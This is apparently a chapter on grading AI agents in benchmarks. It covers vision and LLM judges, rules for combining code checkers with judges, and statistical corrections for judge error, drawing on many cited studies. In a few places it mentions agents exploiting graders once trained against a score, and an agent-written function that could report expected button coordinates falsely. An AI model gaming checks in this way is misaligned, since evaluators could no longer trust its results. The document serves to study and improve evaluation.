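In *Text-to-CadQuery* (2025), two doctoral students with CAD experience judged whether each of 180 pairs of shapes showed the same design. In 27 pairs, the students agreed with each other, but a Gemini judge and a geometric threshold gave different verdicts. The students' verdict matched Gemini's in 23 of those pairs. However, the students and Gemini all worked from rendered images, and they accepted some parts with wrong dimensions that the geometric metrics caught. A vision judge can therefore agree closely with people because both miss errors that aren't visible in the images.

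### Overall ratings and narrow questions

A vision model can rate a whole picture, for example from 0 to 100, or answer yes-or-no questions about visible features, such as "Does any text overlap the bars?" In *IChart2Code*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried both methods on 200 interactive charts, with the same model and evidence.

| Aspect | Overall rating: correlation | Overall rating: average error | Yes-or-no items: correlation | Yes-or-no items: average error |
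|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 0.82 | 15 points | 0.96 | 4 points |
| Data | 0.79 | 17 points | 0.95 | 7 points |
| Interaction | 0.74 | 20 points | 0.92 | 9 points |

The comparison favours the yes-or-no items, because each human score was the percentage of those same items that people marked as met. The judge giving overall ratings did not have the item list. Overall ratings from people would be a fairer reference for both judges.

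The judge was also less reliable on data than on appearance. Humans rejected 23% of the data items it passed, compared with 6% of the appearance items, which is another reason to check plotted values with code. A single screenshot can't show how an interactive chart behaves. One heatmap looked right at first but displayed the wrong values when the user pointed at a cell. The evaluation program therefore performs each action in a browser and records the result.

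Narrow questions also did better on slides, where the human rankings didn't depend on the checklist. In *PresentBench*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had people rank decks from five systems on 24 tasks. A judge that answered about 54 questions per task, plus one per slide on unsupported content, had an average rank correlation of 0.53 with the human rankings. Ratings from 1 to 5 reached 0.30, and a vision model that ranked the five decks directly reached 0.26. The human rankings had a correlation of 0.66 with each other.

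But people typically ranked all five decks in about three minutes, which is too little time to check facts. Dropping the questions about unsupported content raised the checklist's correlation to 0.67. Chen and colleagues reasonably keep those questions, because a quick preference is a poor test of factual accuracy.

Other results for overall ratings are mixed. In *Aligned Multi-View Scripts for Universal Chart-to-Code Generation* (2026), GPT-4o's scores from 0 to 100 had a correlation of 0.74 with the average of three annotators' scores. In *Seeing Like a Designer Without One* (2025), three vision models' ratings of slide decks had correlations of only 0.26 to 0.46 with audience ratings, compared with 0.83 for a method that combines design measurements with CLIP. The study used six decks, so the 95% interval around 0.83 runs from about 0.05 to 0.98, and the ranking of the methods could easily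 change.

Vision judges also miss specific defects. Periasami and colleagues took 71 redrawn images that two judges had rated at least 4.5 out of 5 and planted one error in each. One judge lowered its score for the affected category in 65 cases, and the other did so in 68. Both did worst on geometry errors, and one missed a bar removed from a chart, which pixel error also underrates. The test included no harmless edits, so it doesn't show whether the judges also penalise differences that don't matter.

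Judges can also be too harsh. In *neuralCAD-Edit* (2026), five CAD experts rated each edit to a 3D model. Edits made by people had an acceptance rate of 0.78 with the experts but 0.45 with GPT-5.2, the model the researchers had found best for judging. The choice of images can also affect accuracy. In *ExpConCAD* (2026), a judge's scores for CAD models matched human ratings better with two rendered views than with three. Even in BankerVerifierBench, where the criteria are narrow, the best judges were wrong on about 16% of the criteria for fonts, colours and layout.

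### AgencyBench's paired judges

*AgencyBench* (Li, Shi et al., 2026) combines a code judge with a vision judge. Of its 138 tasks, 65 involve building games or web front ends. For these, a script opens the agent's program in a sandbox, clicks through it and saves screenshots and recordings. Gemini 2.5 Pro grades them, while Claude Sonnet 4 grades the code against the rubric. The vision judge must mark any feature it can't see as "Not Demonstrated". Each judge gives a score from 0 to 10, and the final score is the average.

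Four experts independently scored 50 held-out tasks, and Li and colleagues report a kappa of 0.93 between the human and LLM scores. This is very high for an 11-point scale, but hard to interpret because they don't say whether the kappa gives partial credit for near misses, how they combined the four experts' scores, or how often the experts agreed with each other. They also give no separate result for the vision judge. If the sample had the same mix of tasks as the benchmark, only about 24 of the 50 would have used the vision judge.

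Averaging can also hide a visual failure. A game gets 2 for its appearance only when evidence is missing or a system is broken, but with 10 for its code it would still average 6, which is the pass mark.

Some of the visual criteria don't need a vision model. One task requires a game board 640 pixels wide, give or take four, and a browser can measure that width exactly. The measurement should come from the browser, not from the agent's own code. The same rubric gets the start button's position from a function the agent writes, which could return the expected coordinates even if the button is somewhere else.

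### When a metric can decide the grade

A metric can determine the grade when the task allows only one acceptable appearance and the benchmark controls the rendering. For image editing, OpenAI's *Image Evals for Image Generation and Editing Use Cases* (2026) recommends checking separately that the requested change is correct and that the rest of the image stays the same. If the task is to replace a logo and change nothing else, a program can do the second check by comparing the pixels outside the logo, with a small tolerance for compression. A program can also safely fail a blank image when the task required a chart. For a machined part, it can check a hole's measurements against the tolerance on the drawing, which is more informative than any overall similarity score.

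In most other tasks with a reference, a low similarity score should only trigger review by a judge or an expert, because a correct chart with a different font or a wider margin may score badly. Reviewers should also sample high-scoring work to catch defects like the plate's missing hole. Expert grades on a separate set of deliverables can show where to set the threshold and how many defects it lets through.

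Often there is no single correct reference image. Crowd workers in the *Design2Code* study thought GPT-4V's page was better designed than the original in 64% of cases, so scoring similarity to the original would have penalised some improvements. In *neuralCAD-Edit*, the experts accepted most of the human edits, although these overlapped with the reference edits by only 0.76 on average.

The sales task's instructions also don't specify a chart type, so a similarity score would be of little use. A vision model can still answer narrow questions, such as whether the legend names every series.

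## Rules for combining checkers and LLM judges

In the sales task, a checker grades the total and an LLM judge grades the chart and the memo, so the benchmark needs a rule for combining their grades into one score. Suppose the total is wrong and gets 0, while the judge gives the chart 0.8 and the memo 0.9. One common rule gives this workbook a score slightly above 0.5, and two others give it 0.

### Three scores for the same workbook

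A *weighted sum* adds the parts' scores s in proportion to their weights w, which add up to 1:

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃

With weights of 0.4 for the total, 0.2 for the chart and 0.4 for the memo, the workbook scores 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.52.

*Gate and score* multiplies a quality score by one or more gates g, each of which is 0 or 1:

score = g₁ × g₂ × … × quality

If the total is a gate, the workbook scores 0 because its total is wrong. If the total were right, the score would depend only on the chart, weighted one third, and the memo, weighted two thirds.

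Under *all must pass*, the score is 1 if every part passes and 0 otherwise. Parts with a graded score need a pass mark, which is 0.7 here.

| Workbook | Weighted sum | Gate on the total | All must pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong total, chart 0.8, memo 0.9 | 0.52 | 0 | 0 |
| Right total, chart 0.8, memo 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Right total, chart 0.3, memo 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Right total, chart 0.2, memo 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0 |

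The score of 0.52 suits a draft that an analyst will check and correct, because repairing a formula and one figure in the memo may take only a few minutes and most of the work can stay. It also suits developers who want to see whether a weak agent is improving, which they could hardly see from a long column of zeros. If the workbook goes straight to a manager who will act on the total, the score of 0 is more suitable, because a good chart doesn't make up for a wrong total and a persuasive memo may even make the error more harmful. The all-must-pass rule is appropriate when nobody will repair any part of the work before using it.

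A pass mark can make part of a weighted sum work almost like a gate. If its total is wrong, the workbook can score at most 0.6, so a pass mark of 0.75 would fail it even if everything else were perfect. But it could still score 0.8 and pass without a chart. In general, scoring zero on a part guarantees an overall fail only if that part's weight is greater than 1 minus the pass mark. Benchmark builders should check this for every part they consider essential.

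Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *KnowU-Bench*, use a weighted sum to grade agents on a simulated Android phone:

score = λ × rule score + (1 − λ) × judge score

If the user asks for lunch, rules can check that an order exists, while the judge assesses whether the meal suits preferences that the agent had to infer from the user's history or ask about. The weight λ is 1 when code can grade the whole task and 0 when only the judge can. In between, the judge should get more weight when more of the requirements depend on preferences. (Chen and colleagues describe λ itself as proportional to the share of such requirements, which would do the opposite, so they presumably mean 1 − λ.)

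The weights vary, so different kinds of task have different graders. Strong models did about 30% worse on average when success depended on personal preferences or on acting without being asked. If the judge is stricter than the rules, part of the drop on the personalised tasks comes from the grading.

### All must pass in customer service

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CXBENCH*, test customer-service agents in six regulated fields, including banking and insurance. Two agents may file the same bank dispute, but only one tells the customer that the bank also needs written confirmation and where to send it. A check of the final state would pass both. The benchmark therefore requires a correct outcome and a correct process, and two graders must approve the process:

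process = rules AND judge

success = outcome AND process

The rules check things like the order of events and whether the agent was allowed to use a tool. The judge checks the meaning of what the agent told the customer, for example whether it made a misleading promise. If the judge finds any requirement unmet, even a minor one, the run fails.

Seven models each attempted 120 tasks. Of the 840 runs, 582 reached the right outcome, but only 116 of those also passed both process graders. Of the other 466, the judge alone rejected 329, the rules alone rejected 38, and both rejected 99. These counts are enough to calculate the success rate under each combination of graders.

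| Graders used besides the outcome check | Successful runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 582 | 69% |
| Rules | 445 | 53% |
| Judge | 154 | 18% |
| Rules and judge | 116 | 14% |

Yu and colleagues call the 466 rejected runs "false-passes", but this label rests on the benchmark's own process verdict, so experts might accept some of them. One expert labelled 120 runs during the judge's development. The judge passed 10 of the 93 runs that the expert failed (11%) and failed 4 of the 27 that the expert passed (15%). The second rate has a 95% interval of about 6% to 32%. Both true error rates may be higher because the researchers used these runs to refine the judge.

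Under this rule, an agent that fails any check fails the task, so one questionable check can change the results a lot. For example, one insurance check requires the agent to read the policy summary before confirming that the caller may report a claim. This requirement comes from an institution's workflow, not from the cited regulations. Removing the check would raise one model's successes from 18 to 24 out of 120.

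In a more extreme case, graders penalised an agent for submitting forms directly even though it had been given permission to do so. Normally, the benchmark's software submits a form after the customer confirms it, and the agent is not allowed to submit it. GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 20.8% in the normal setting to 0.8% when it had access to the submission tools. Without the checks on how forms were submitted, its success rate with the tools was 18.3%, which is not clearly different from 20.8%.

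The rule can also hide disagreement between judges. When Yu and colleagues regraded 720 runs with another judge model, 92% of the combined process verdicts stayed the same, partly because runs that broke a rule fail whatever either judge decides. The success rate of one model, GLM-5.1, still rose from 21.7% to 28.3%.

### Rule first, with the judge as fallback

A strict checker often rejects correct answers in an unexpected form. One remedy is to accept its passes and send everything else to a judge. Huawei Cloud's Post-Training Team (2026), in *SearchArt*, uses this rule as a reward for training web-search agents, not as a benchmark score:

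reward = 1 if a rule confirms the answer, otherwise the judge's score from 0 to 1

The rules look for an exact match, an equal number or an equal set. If they find none, the result is "inconclusive", and the judge compares the answer with the reference. This lets the judge accept paraphrases, translations and alternative names, while obvious matches cost no model call. (The full reward is itself a weighted sum, with further terms for well-formed tool calls and a suitable number of turns.)

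The rule never returns a fail, so the judge also grades answers that code could safely reject. Suppose an agent gives 100 wrong answers, 60 of them plain numbers that differ from the reference. A judge that passes 10% of wrong answers would pass about ten of them. If the rule rejected the 60 wrong numbers, the judge would grade only the other 40 answers and pass about four.

In the sales task, a checker could use all three verdicts: pass if the labelled total is right, fail if it is wrong, and refer the case to the judge if it finds no labelled total. The judge could then identify the cell that holds the total, and code could compare the number.

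### How the graders' errors combine

Suppose a checker and a judge both assess whether the total is right. The checker has a false pass rate of 10% and a false fail rate of 5%, while the judge's rates are 20% and 10%. If their errors are independent and both graders must pass the work, the combined rates are

false pass rate = 0.10 × 0.20 = 2%

false fail rate = 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 14.5%

A wrong total gets through only if both graders miss it, but a right total fails if either one makes a mistake. With a fallback judge, work passes if either grader accepts it, so the effect is the opposite:

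false pass rate = 1 − 0.90 × 0.80 = 28%

false fail rate = 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%

A benchmark can also have an expert decide the cases where the checker and the LLM judge disagree. If the expert is always right, the only remaining errors are those that both graders make. The table shows the results of applying each rule to 100 workbooks, 30 of which have a correct total.

| Rule | False pass rate | False fail rate | Workbooks passed | Wrong totals among them |
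|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker alone | 10% | 5% | 35.5 | 7 |
| Judge alone | 20% | 10% | 41 | 14 |
| Both must pass | 2% | 14.5% | 27 | 1.4 |
| Judge as fallback | 28% | 0.5% | 49.5 | 19.6 |
| Expert decides disagreements | 2% | 0.5% | 31 | 1.4 |

The expert would have to review about 22 of the 100 workbooks. Reviewing that share of a large benchmark would be a lot of work, but far less than grading all of it. OpenComputer similarly used disagreements to find faulty checkers.

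The fallback rule looks bad here because the checker already accepts most correct work. It makes more sense with an exact-match checker, which almost never passes a wrong answer but rejects many right ones. If the checker has a false pass rate of 1% and a false fail rate of 40%, and the judge has rates of 10% and 5%, the fallback rule gives a false pass rate of 10.9% and a false fail rate of 2%. Requiring both to pass would fail 43% of correct answers.

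All these figures assume that the two graders assess the same property. Most combined benchmarks divide the properties between them, which removes much of the protection against false passes. Suppose the checker grades only the total and the judge only the memo, with the same rates as in the table. A workbook with a right total and a bad memo passes if the checker is right and the judge is wrong, which happens 0.95 × 0.20 = 19% of the time, barely less than the 20% for the judge alone. A flawless workbook still fails 14.5% of the time, as it would if both graders assessed the same property.

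### Shared blind spots

Independence is a strong assumption even when both graders check the same property. Suppose the expected total wrongly includes refunds, and the checker and the judge both use it. A workbook with the same mistake will pass both. If 8% of the wrong workbooks contain a mistake that neither grader can detect, the combined false pass rate rises from 2% to about 8.3%, although the graders' separate rates are still 10% and 20%. In the worst case the combined rate is 10%, the lower of the two, and the grader with the higher rate adds no protection.

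A fallback judge also corrects fewer of the checker's false fails when the two make the same errors. For example, an ambiguous instruction may lead both to reject the same good work.

Graders are more likely to make different mistakes if they use different evidence, for example if code reads the cells and a vision model looks at the page. Choosing another judge model may not help when both models receive the same incomplete text extract. Agents can exploit either kind of grader, so error rates may rise once developers train agents against the score.

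To find shared blind spots, experts have to grade a sample of work on which the graders agree. Disagreements alone can't reveal them.

### Claw-Eval's hybrid pipeline

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, report one of the few direct comparisons between a plain judge and a combined system. Their benchmark has 300 tasks, such as handling email and calendars, interpreting documents and advising a simulated client. It keeps three records of each run: the trajectory, logs from the simulated services that the agent contacts, and a snapshot of the final state. Code checks objective conditions in these records, and an LLM judge grades open-ended criteria. The score combines a safety gate with a weighted sum:

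score = safety × (0.8 × completion + 0.2 × robustness)

Robustness is the share of tool types with a deliberately injected error from which the agent recovered. It is 1 if no tool had such an error. The main experiment had no injected errors, so every safe run started with 0.2 points and could reach the pass mark of 0.75 with a completion score of only 0.69. When errors are present, an agent that completes the task can still pass with a robustness of 0, because full completion earns 0.8 points.

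To test the grading, Ye and colleagues gave a plain judge, Gemini 3 Flash, the full conversation, including every tool call, and the graders' source code. It lacked only the service logs and the snapshots. Across more than 2,000 runs by five models, the judge missed 12 of the 27 safety violations (44%) and 15 of the 118 robustness problems (13%) that the hybrid pipeline found.

These figures use the hybrid pipeline as the reference rather than an expert panel. With only 27 violations, the 95% interval around the 44% runs from about 28% to 63%. Ye and colleagues had two human annotators, whom they don't describe as experts, independently review all the disputed cases without knowing which system had flagged them. After settling their disagreements, the annotators sided with the pipeline in all 12 safety cases and in 13 of the 15 robustness cases.

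The review also included 100 control cases on which the systems agreed. The annotators found a problem in two of the 50 cases that both systems had cleared, and no problem in three of the 50 that both had flagged. Ye and colleagues chose the controls to match the disputed cases, so these rates may not hold for all runs. But if even 1% of the 2,000 runs contained a problem that both systems missed, about 20 problems would be uncounted. The plain judge's true miss rate would be higher than reported, and the pipeline's would no longer be zero.

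The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better evidence and how much from using code. Ye and colleagues observe that the judge sometimes had the rule but failed to apply it, or excused the agent's violation. In other cases, the violation was visible only in the withheld logs. Giving the plain judge those logs would separate the two causes.

The pipeline's judges exactly matched the annotators' agreed scores on 95% of 300 open-ended criteria assigned to them. This supports the division of labour, although it is hard to say how difficult those criteria were without the rate of agreement between the two annotators.

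### The grading design of Agents' Last Exam

Agents' Last Exam, published in June 2026, relies much more heavily on code. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) collected 1,490 tasks from professional projects in 55 fields. Each task has its own grading program, which can use several types of comparison.

| What the program compares | Example | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| A short answer, or a digital fingerprint of it | A secret code hidden in a program | Code |
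| Fields in a table, each with a tolerance | Figures from a company's annual report | Code |
| Shapes | The surface of a machined part | Code |
| The state of a system after fixed inputs | An architect's energy simulation | Code |
| The behaviour of a program that the agent wrote | A data pipeline run on hidden tests | Code |
| Appearance | A copy of a computer game | Vision model |
| Free text | Part of a summary of investment research | LLM judge with a rubric |

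The most common way to combine the results is gate and score. In a machining task, the agent plans the path of a cutting tool. If the tool would collide with something or cut too deep, the score is 0. Otherwise, the program compares the simulated part with a reference at 10,000 points on its surface:

score = 0.70 × share of points within 0.3 mm + 0.30 × share within 2.0 mm

A part with 80% of its points within 0.3 mm and 95% within 2.0 mm would score 0.845. The gate makes sense here because an accurate shape is useless if the tool crashes before finishing the part. Other tasks use a weighted sum of several measures, the average of a list of yes-or-no answers, or the average over matching pairs of files.

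Gates can also determine a grade for less convincing reasons. One task requires a printable orchestral score, a MIDI file of the music and a screenshot of the notation software. The grader gives 0 if any of the three is missing, before comparing any of the music. A client would want the printable score, but might not care about the screenshot, which mainly shows that the agent used the software. In the published example, the agent exported the MIDI file but got 0 because the grader could not confirm the other two.

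Most of the grading programs also return 0 early if one of the benchmark's own reference files is missing, which is harder to defend. Sun and colleagues do this so that a faulty setup can't inflate a score, but it penalizes the agent for the benchmark's mistake. Reporting an error instead, as TimeWarp's checkers do, would avoid both problems.

### Narrow questions for visual work

The benchmark rejects any task whose only proposed grader is a model asked whether the result looks right. Its builders then have to find something more specific to check, or drop the task. They worry that new versions of a judge model would change the ranking of agents, and that a general impression can't distinguish correct work from nearly correct work. Anyone with the agent's files can also rerun a checking program without paying for a model.

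Code alone grades 93.2% of the published task types, and the other 6.8% use an LLM judge, mostly for visual work. The judge answers yes-or-no questions, and code turns the answers into a score. In a task that involves rebuilding a game, the gate question is whether an orange circle, which identifies the required game software, is visible in the top-left corner of the window. The judge also checks whether the map layout and the player's status match the original.

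Some questions are less narrow, such as "Is the final material appearance acceptable enough to pass?" The judge has a reference image but still has to decide what "acceptable" means, so the answer depends on the model's impression even though the format is yes-or-no. Using a vision model's answer as a gate is also risky, since a single mistake about the orange circle would set the whole score to 0.

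Experts supplied the benchmark's projects, and a committee checked whether the reference outputs were correct and the tolerances were reasonable. This review supports the tasks and references, but it doesn't show how often the finished graders are right. Sun and colleagues report no comparison between the benchmark's scores and expert grades of agents' work. Such a comparison seems worthwhile, because *Veritas* found defective checkers in this benchmark.

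The published results also show that agents can rank differently by full-credit rate than by average score, which counts partial work. On the easiest set of tasks, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 earned full credit on 38.1% and had an average score of 64.7%. ALE-Claw, the benchmark team's own agent software, used the same model and earned full credit on 32.8%, but its average score was higher, at 67.4%.

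### Choosing a grader and a role for each criterion

For each criterion, a benchmark builder has to decide whether to grade it with code, an LLM judge, or both, and how a failure affects the score. Some criteria need both. For example, to grade "The memo states the correct total," a judge can extract the relevant figure from the memo and code can check it against the correct total.

A gate should be essential and easy to check accurately, because an error there affects the whole score. For example, a checker might wrongly fail 5% of correct totals. A workbook with a correct total, a chart score of 0.8 and a memo score of 0.9 would then lose an average of 4.3 points out of 100 if the total is a gate, but 2 points under the weighted sum.

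| Criterion in the sales task | Grader | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| The original data file is unchanged | Code | Gate |
| The total is right | Code, with a judge to locate an unlabelled total | Gate if the manager will rely on it unchecked, otherwise weighted |
| The memo states the same total as the workbook | Judge extracts the figure; code compares it | Same as for the total |
| The chart plots the right cells | Code | Weighted |
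| The chart is readable | Vision model with narrow questions | Weighted |
| The explanation follows from the data | LLM judge with access to the workbook | Weighted |

The judge should give evidence with each verdict. In CXBench, the judge must name the requirement, give its verdict, and cite the event in the trajectory that supports the verdict. A reviewer can then go straight to the disputed message instead of rereading the whole conversation. A program can also confirm that the cited event exists and contains the quoted words. This check would catch invented evidence, but it would miss cases where the judge quotes a real sentence and misunderstands it.

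## Correcting benchmark scores for judge errors

Some verdicts will be wrong however a benchmark combines its graders. If researchers know how often an LLM judge errs in each direction, they can use simple algebra to estimate the score experts would have given. This correction can make a comparison worse, though, when the error rates were measured on a different agent.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

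Call the share of work that experts would pass the true rate, and the share that the judge passes the judged rate. The judge's passes consist of good work that it recognises and bad work that it misses:

judged rate = true rate × (1 − false fail rate) + (1 − true rate) × false pass rate

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

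true rate = (judged rate − false pass rate) / (1 − false pass rate − false fail rate)

The judge in the earlier worked example had a false pass rate of 40% and a false fail rate of 3.6%, and it marked 79.5% of criteria as met. The formula gives (0.795 − 0.40) / 0.564 = 70%, which is what the experts found. (It has to, because the error rates come from the same 200 criteria.)

If the same judge grades two new agents at 90% and 60%, their corrected rates are about 89% and 35%, so the gap between them grows from 30 points to 53. The judge's errors shrink the gap, and the formula reverses this by dividing by Youden's J, which is 0.56 here. The judge also overstates the rate of every agent whose true rate is below about 92%.

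When J is close to zero, the formula greatly magnifies sampling error. The correction also can't recover defects from a judge that never reports any. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge reported no defects in a batch of work by transaction agents, although human reviewers confirmed 23, so the formula gave a defect rate of zero or less.

### How uncertain is the corrected rate?

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, object to the common practice of publishing the judged rate alone. They recommend the Rogan–Gladen correction with a confidence interval that covers uncertainty in both the judged rate and the error rates. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the variance is

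[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − θ)² × a(1 − a)/m₀ + θ² × b(1 − b)/m₁] / (1 − a − b)²

Here q is the judge's pass rate on n new verdicts, and θ is the corrected pass rate. The false pass rate, a, is measured on m₀ pieces of work that experts failed, and the false fail rate, b, is measured on m₁ pieces that experts passed.

With 2,000 new verdicts per agent, the corrected rates above are 89% ± 6 points and 35% ± 15 points. More than 90% of the variance for the weaker agent comes from having only 60 expert-failed criteria, so running the judge on more work would barely narrow that agent's interval. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest a small pilot to find which error rate needs more expert grades. Both intervals above assume that the verdicts are independent. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) avoids that assumption for its judged rates by resampling whole papers.

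In one illustration by Lee and colleagues, about 200 expert labels are enough for an interval narrower than ten points. This case is unusually favourable because the judged rate equals the judge's false pass rate of 30%, so the estimated true rate is zero and the formula cuts off the part of the interval below zero. With a judged rate of 50%, the same labels give an interval about 21 points wide.

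The method was also tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, the correction reduced the average bias for all six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95–99% of the time.

But researchers could use the human grades alone, and none of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena would have given a more precise result. For a judge with equal error rates, the correction can be more precise than human grades alone only if both rates are below about 15%, even with unlimited judged outputs. GPT-4.1 mini met the condition on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

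### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates the judge's average error directly, without separating false passes from false fails:

true rate ≈ judge's average over all outputs + average of (expert − judge) over a random expert-graded sample

Suppose a judge passes 1,600 of 2,000 outputs, or 80%. Experts grade a random sample of 200 of the 2,000 and pass 140, while the judge passes 159 of the same 200. The experts' pass rate on the sample differs from the judge's by (140 − 159) / 200 = −9.5 points, so the corrected estimate for all 2,000 outputs is 80 − 9.5 = 70.5%.

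Its variance is approximately

variance of the judge's verdicts / 2,000 + variance of the expert–judge differences / 200

If the judge is accurate, most differences are zero and the second term is small. If it is poor, the differences vary more than the experts' grades do, so using the judge makes the estimate less precise.

The table shows the margin of error, in percentage points, for a 95% interval when the true rate is 70%, with 2,000 judged outputs and 200 expert grades. The expert grades alone would give a margin of 6.4 points.

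| Judge's false pass and false fail rates | Rogan–Gladen | Prediction-powered | Tuned prediction-powered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 3% | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| 40% and 4% | 8.2 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| 50% and 30% | 34 | 8.5 | 6.2 |

The tuned version, called PPI++, decides how much weight λ to give the judge:

true rate ≈ expert average on the sample + λ × (judge's average over all outputs − judge's average on the sample)

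Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge's scores. The best λ shrinks towards zero as the judge gets worse, so tuning λ keeps the margin of error below 6.4 points.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples Rogan–Gladen is less precise than prediction-powered inference (PPI) for any imperfect judge that does better than chance, provided the expert-graded work is a random sample. They also compared the methods on human votes between pairs of chatbots, using 10% of the votes (41 to 49) for calibration. The 90% intervals averaged 76–96 points wide for Rogan–Gladen and 27–30 for PPI++. The calibration votes alone would give an interval of roughly 25 points by the usual formula, so PPI++ avoided the very wide intervals that Rogan–Gladen produced with a weak judge,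 but it didn't save any human grading.

Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because it still works when the share of good work changes. Suppose researchers measure the average difference of −9.5 points on an old agent with a true rate of 70%, then apply it to a new agent with a judged rate of 60%. They would get 50.5%, whereas Rogan–Gladen gives 35%, which is correct if the judge's error rates are the same for both agents. This advantage matters only when researchers reuse old expert grades. If experts grade a random sample of the new agent's work, PPI++ is the better choice.

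The sample also has to be random. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most of these methods assume researchers choose what to label without looking at earlier results. Sending experts only the cases that look doubtful would break that assumption, so the calculation would have to account for how the cases were chosen.

### Fourteen judges of programming feedback

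*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a study from the National University of Singapore, shows that a judge can seem accurate and still be weak. The researchers had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Five of the six had to be added to an existing dataset, and labelling their feedback took about 200 person-hours.

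Most judges recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback, so their false pass rates were above 75%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest recognition rate for invalid feedback, 53.5%, but the lowest for valid feedback, 83.8%. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so overall accuracy hid how often the judges passed invalid feedback.

Such a judge is of little use for comparing models because it shrinks the differences between their scores. The experts found 86.5% of GPT-4's feedback valid and 95.4% of Claude 3 Opus's, a gap of 8.9 percentage points. A judge that correctly identifies 96% of valid feedback and 25% of invalid feedback would reduce that gap to about 1.9 points.

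Jain and colleagues tried three remedies:

- A majority vote of the 14 judges had a maximum error of 14.8 points in a model's share of valid feedback, compared with 17.6 for the worst single judge. Much of the error came from missing or badly formatted verdicts, and repairing those reduced it to 4.8.
- A minority veto, which rejects feedback if at least four judges call it invalid, reduced the maximum error to 2.8 points. It still caught only 31% of invalid feedback, so its false passes and false fails must have partly cancelled out.
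- A regression applied the equation behind Rogan–Gladen to every combination of writer and judge. It estimated each writer's share of valid feedback and each judge's error rates together, using expert labels to anchor the results. With labels for five writers, its average error on the sixth was 1.2 points.

The regression's advantage is less impressive than it looks. The veto's 2.8 points is its largest error across six writers, while the regression's 1.2 is an average over six tests, each holding out one writer. Five of the six writers also had shares between 92.8% and 95.4%, so guessing that the held-out writer matches the average of the other five, without reading its feedback, gives an average error of about 2.3 points. Without any expert labels, the regression's error was 15.8 points.

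The regression also assumes that each judge has the same error rates for every writer, which Jain and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. Reusing a Rogan–Gladen correction for a new agent relies on the same assumption.

### How unequal errors reverse a ranking

Suppose two agents, A and B, each complete 200 runs. The judge's false fail rate is 5% for both agents, but its false pass rate is 10% for A and 50% for B, perhaps because B's failed work looks more polished.

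| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that experts pass | 120 (60%) | 100 (50%) |
| Of these, the judge passes | 114 | 95 |
| Runs that experts fail | 80 | 100 |
| Of these, the judge passes | 8 | 50 |
| Judged rate | 61% | 72.5% |

Experts would put A ahead by 10 points, but the judge puts B ahead by 11.5. Correcting both agents with the error rates measured on A widens B's lead to 13.5 points, with A at 60% and B at 73.5%. The formula removes the compression, but it also enlarges the effect of the judge's extra leniency to B by dividing it by J.

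On average, expert grades are 1 point below the judge's for A and 22.5 points below for B. Subtracting these differences corrects the judged rates to 60% and 50%. Expert grades for only 40 random runs per agent would often be enough to show that the judge favours B. They wouldn't show which agent is better, because the corrected gap would be about 10 ± 17 points.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which a judge reversed the ranking of two models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, both small models, answered biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, and Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma appeared 12.7 points worse. A Rogan–Gladen correction that used the same judge error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero.

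Estimating error rates separately for each model gave a Rogan–Gladen interval from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful. PPI++ with separate expert labels put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its interval also missed the true value. The judge's J was only 0.09 for Gemma, so its verdicts provided little information for any method to use.

Fiedler recommends publishing J for each model and the difference in J between models, all with confidence intervals. A large difference is a clear warning against using a shared correction, but a small one doesn't make it safe. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction still produced a gap of 8.9 points between models that were practically tied.

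### Do error rates carry over to new agents?

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* tested this on 35 coding agents that used the same software with different models and settings. Three judges assessed the agents' patches for 250 SWE-bench Verified problems, and the benchmark's tests supplied the reference grades. GPT-6 Sol's false pass rate ranged from 2% to 69% depending on the agent, and the other two judges' rates varied even more.

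On the same tasks, judges were more likely to accept failed patches from agents that solved more problems overall (average rank correlation 0.82). The same relationship held in a follow-up with eight configurations of another coding agent, OpenHands. A likely explanation is that stronger agents make more convincing mistakes. If so, error rates measured on last year's agents will tend to be too low for this year's, and scores corrected with those rates will overstate the improvement.

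The study also compared 20 pairs of successive versions. The average error in the difference between versions was 3.8 points with the judged rates, and 19.5 points when the new version was corrected with the judge's error rates on the old one. On the expert-labelled web tasks of AgentRewardBench, reusing the judge's error rates on another agent raised the average error from 4.3 to 6.7 points. Simulated judges with no favouritism did not show an increase that large, so sampling noise alone doesn't explain the increase.

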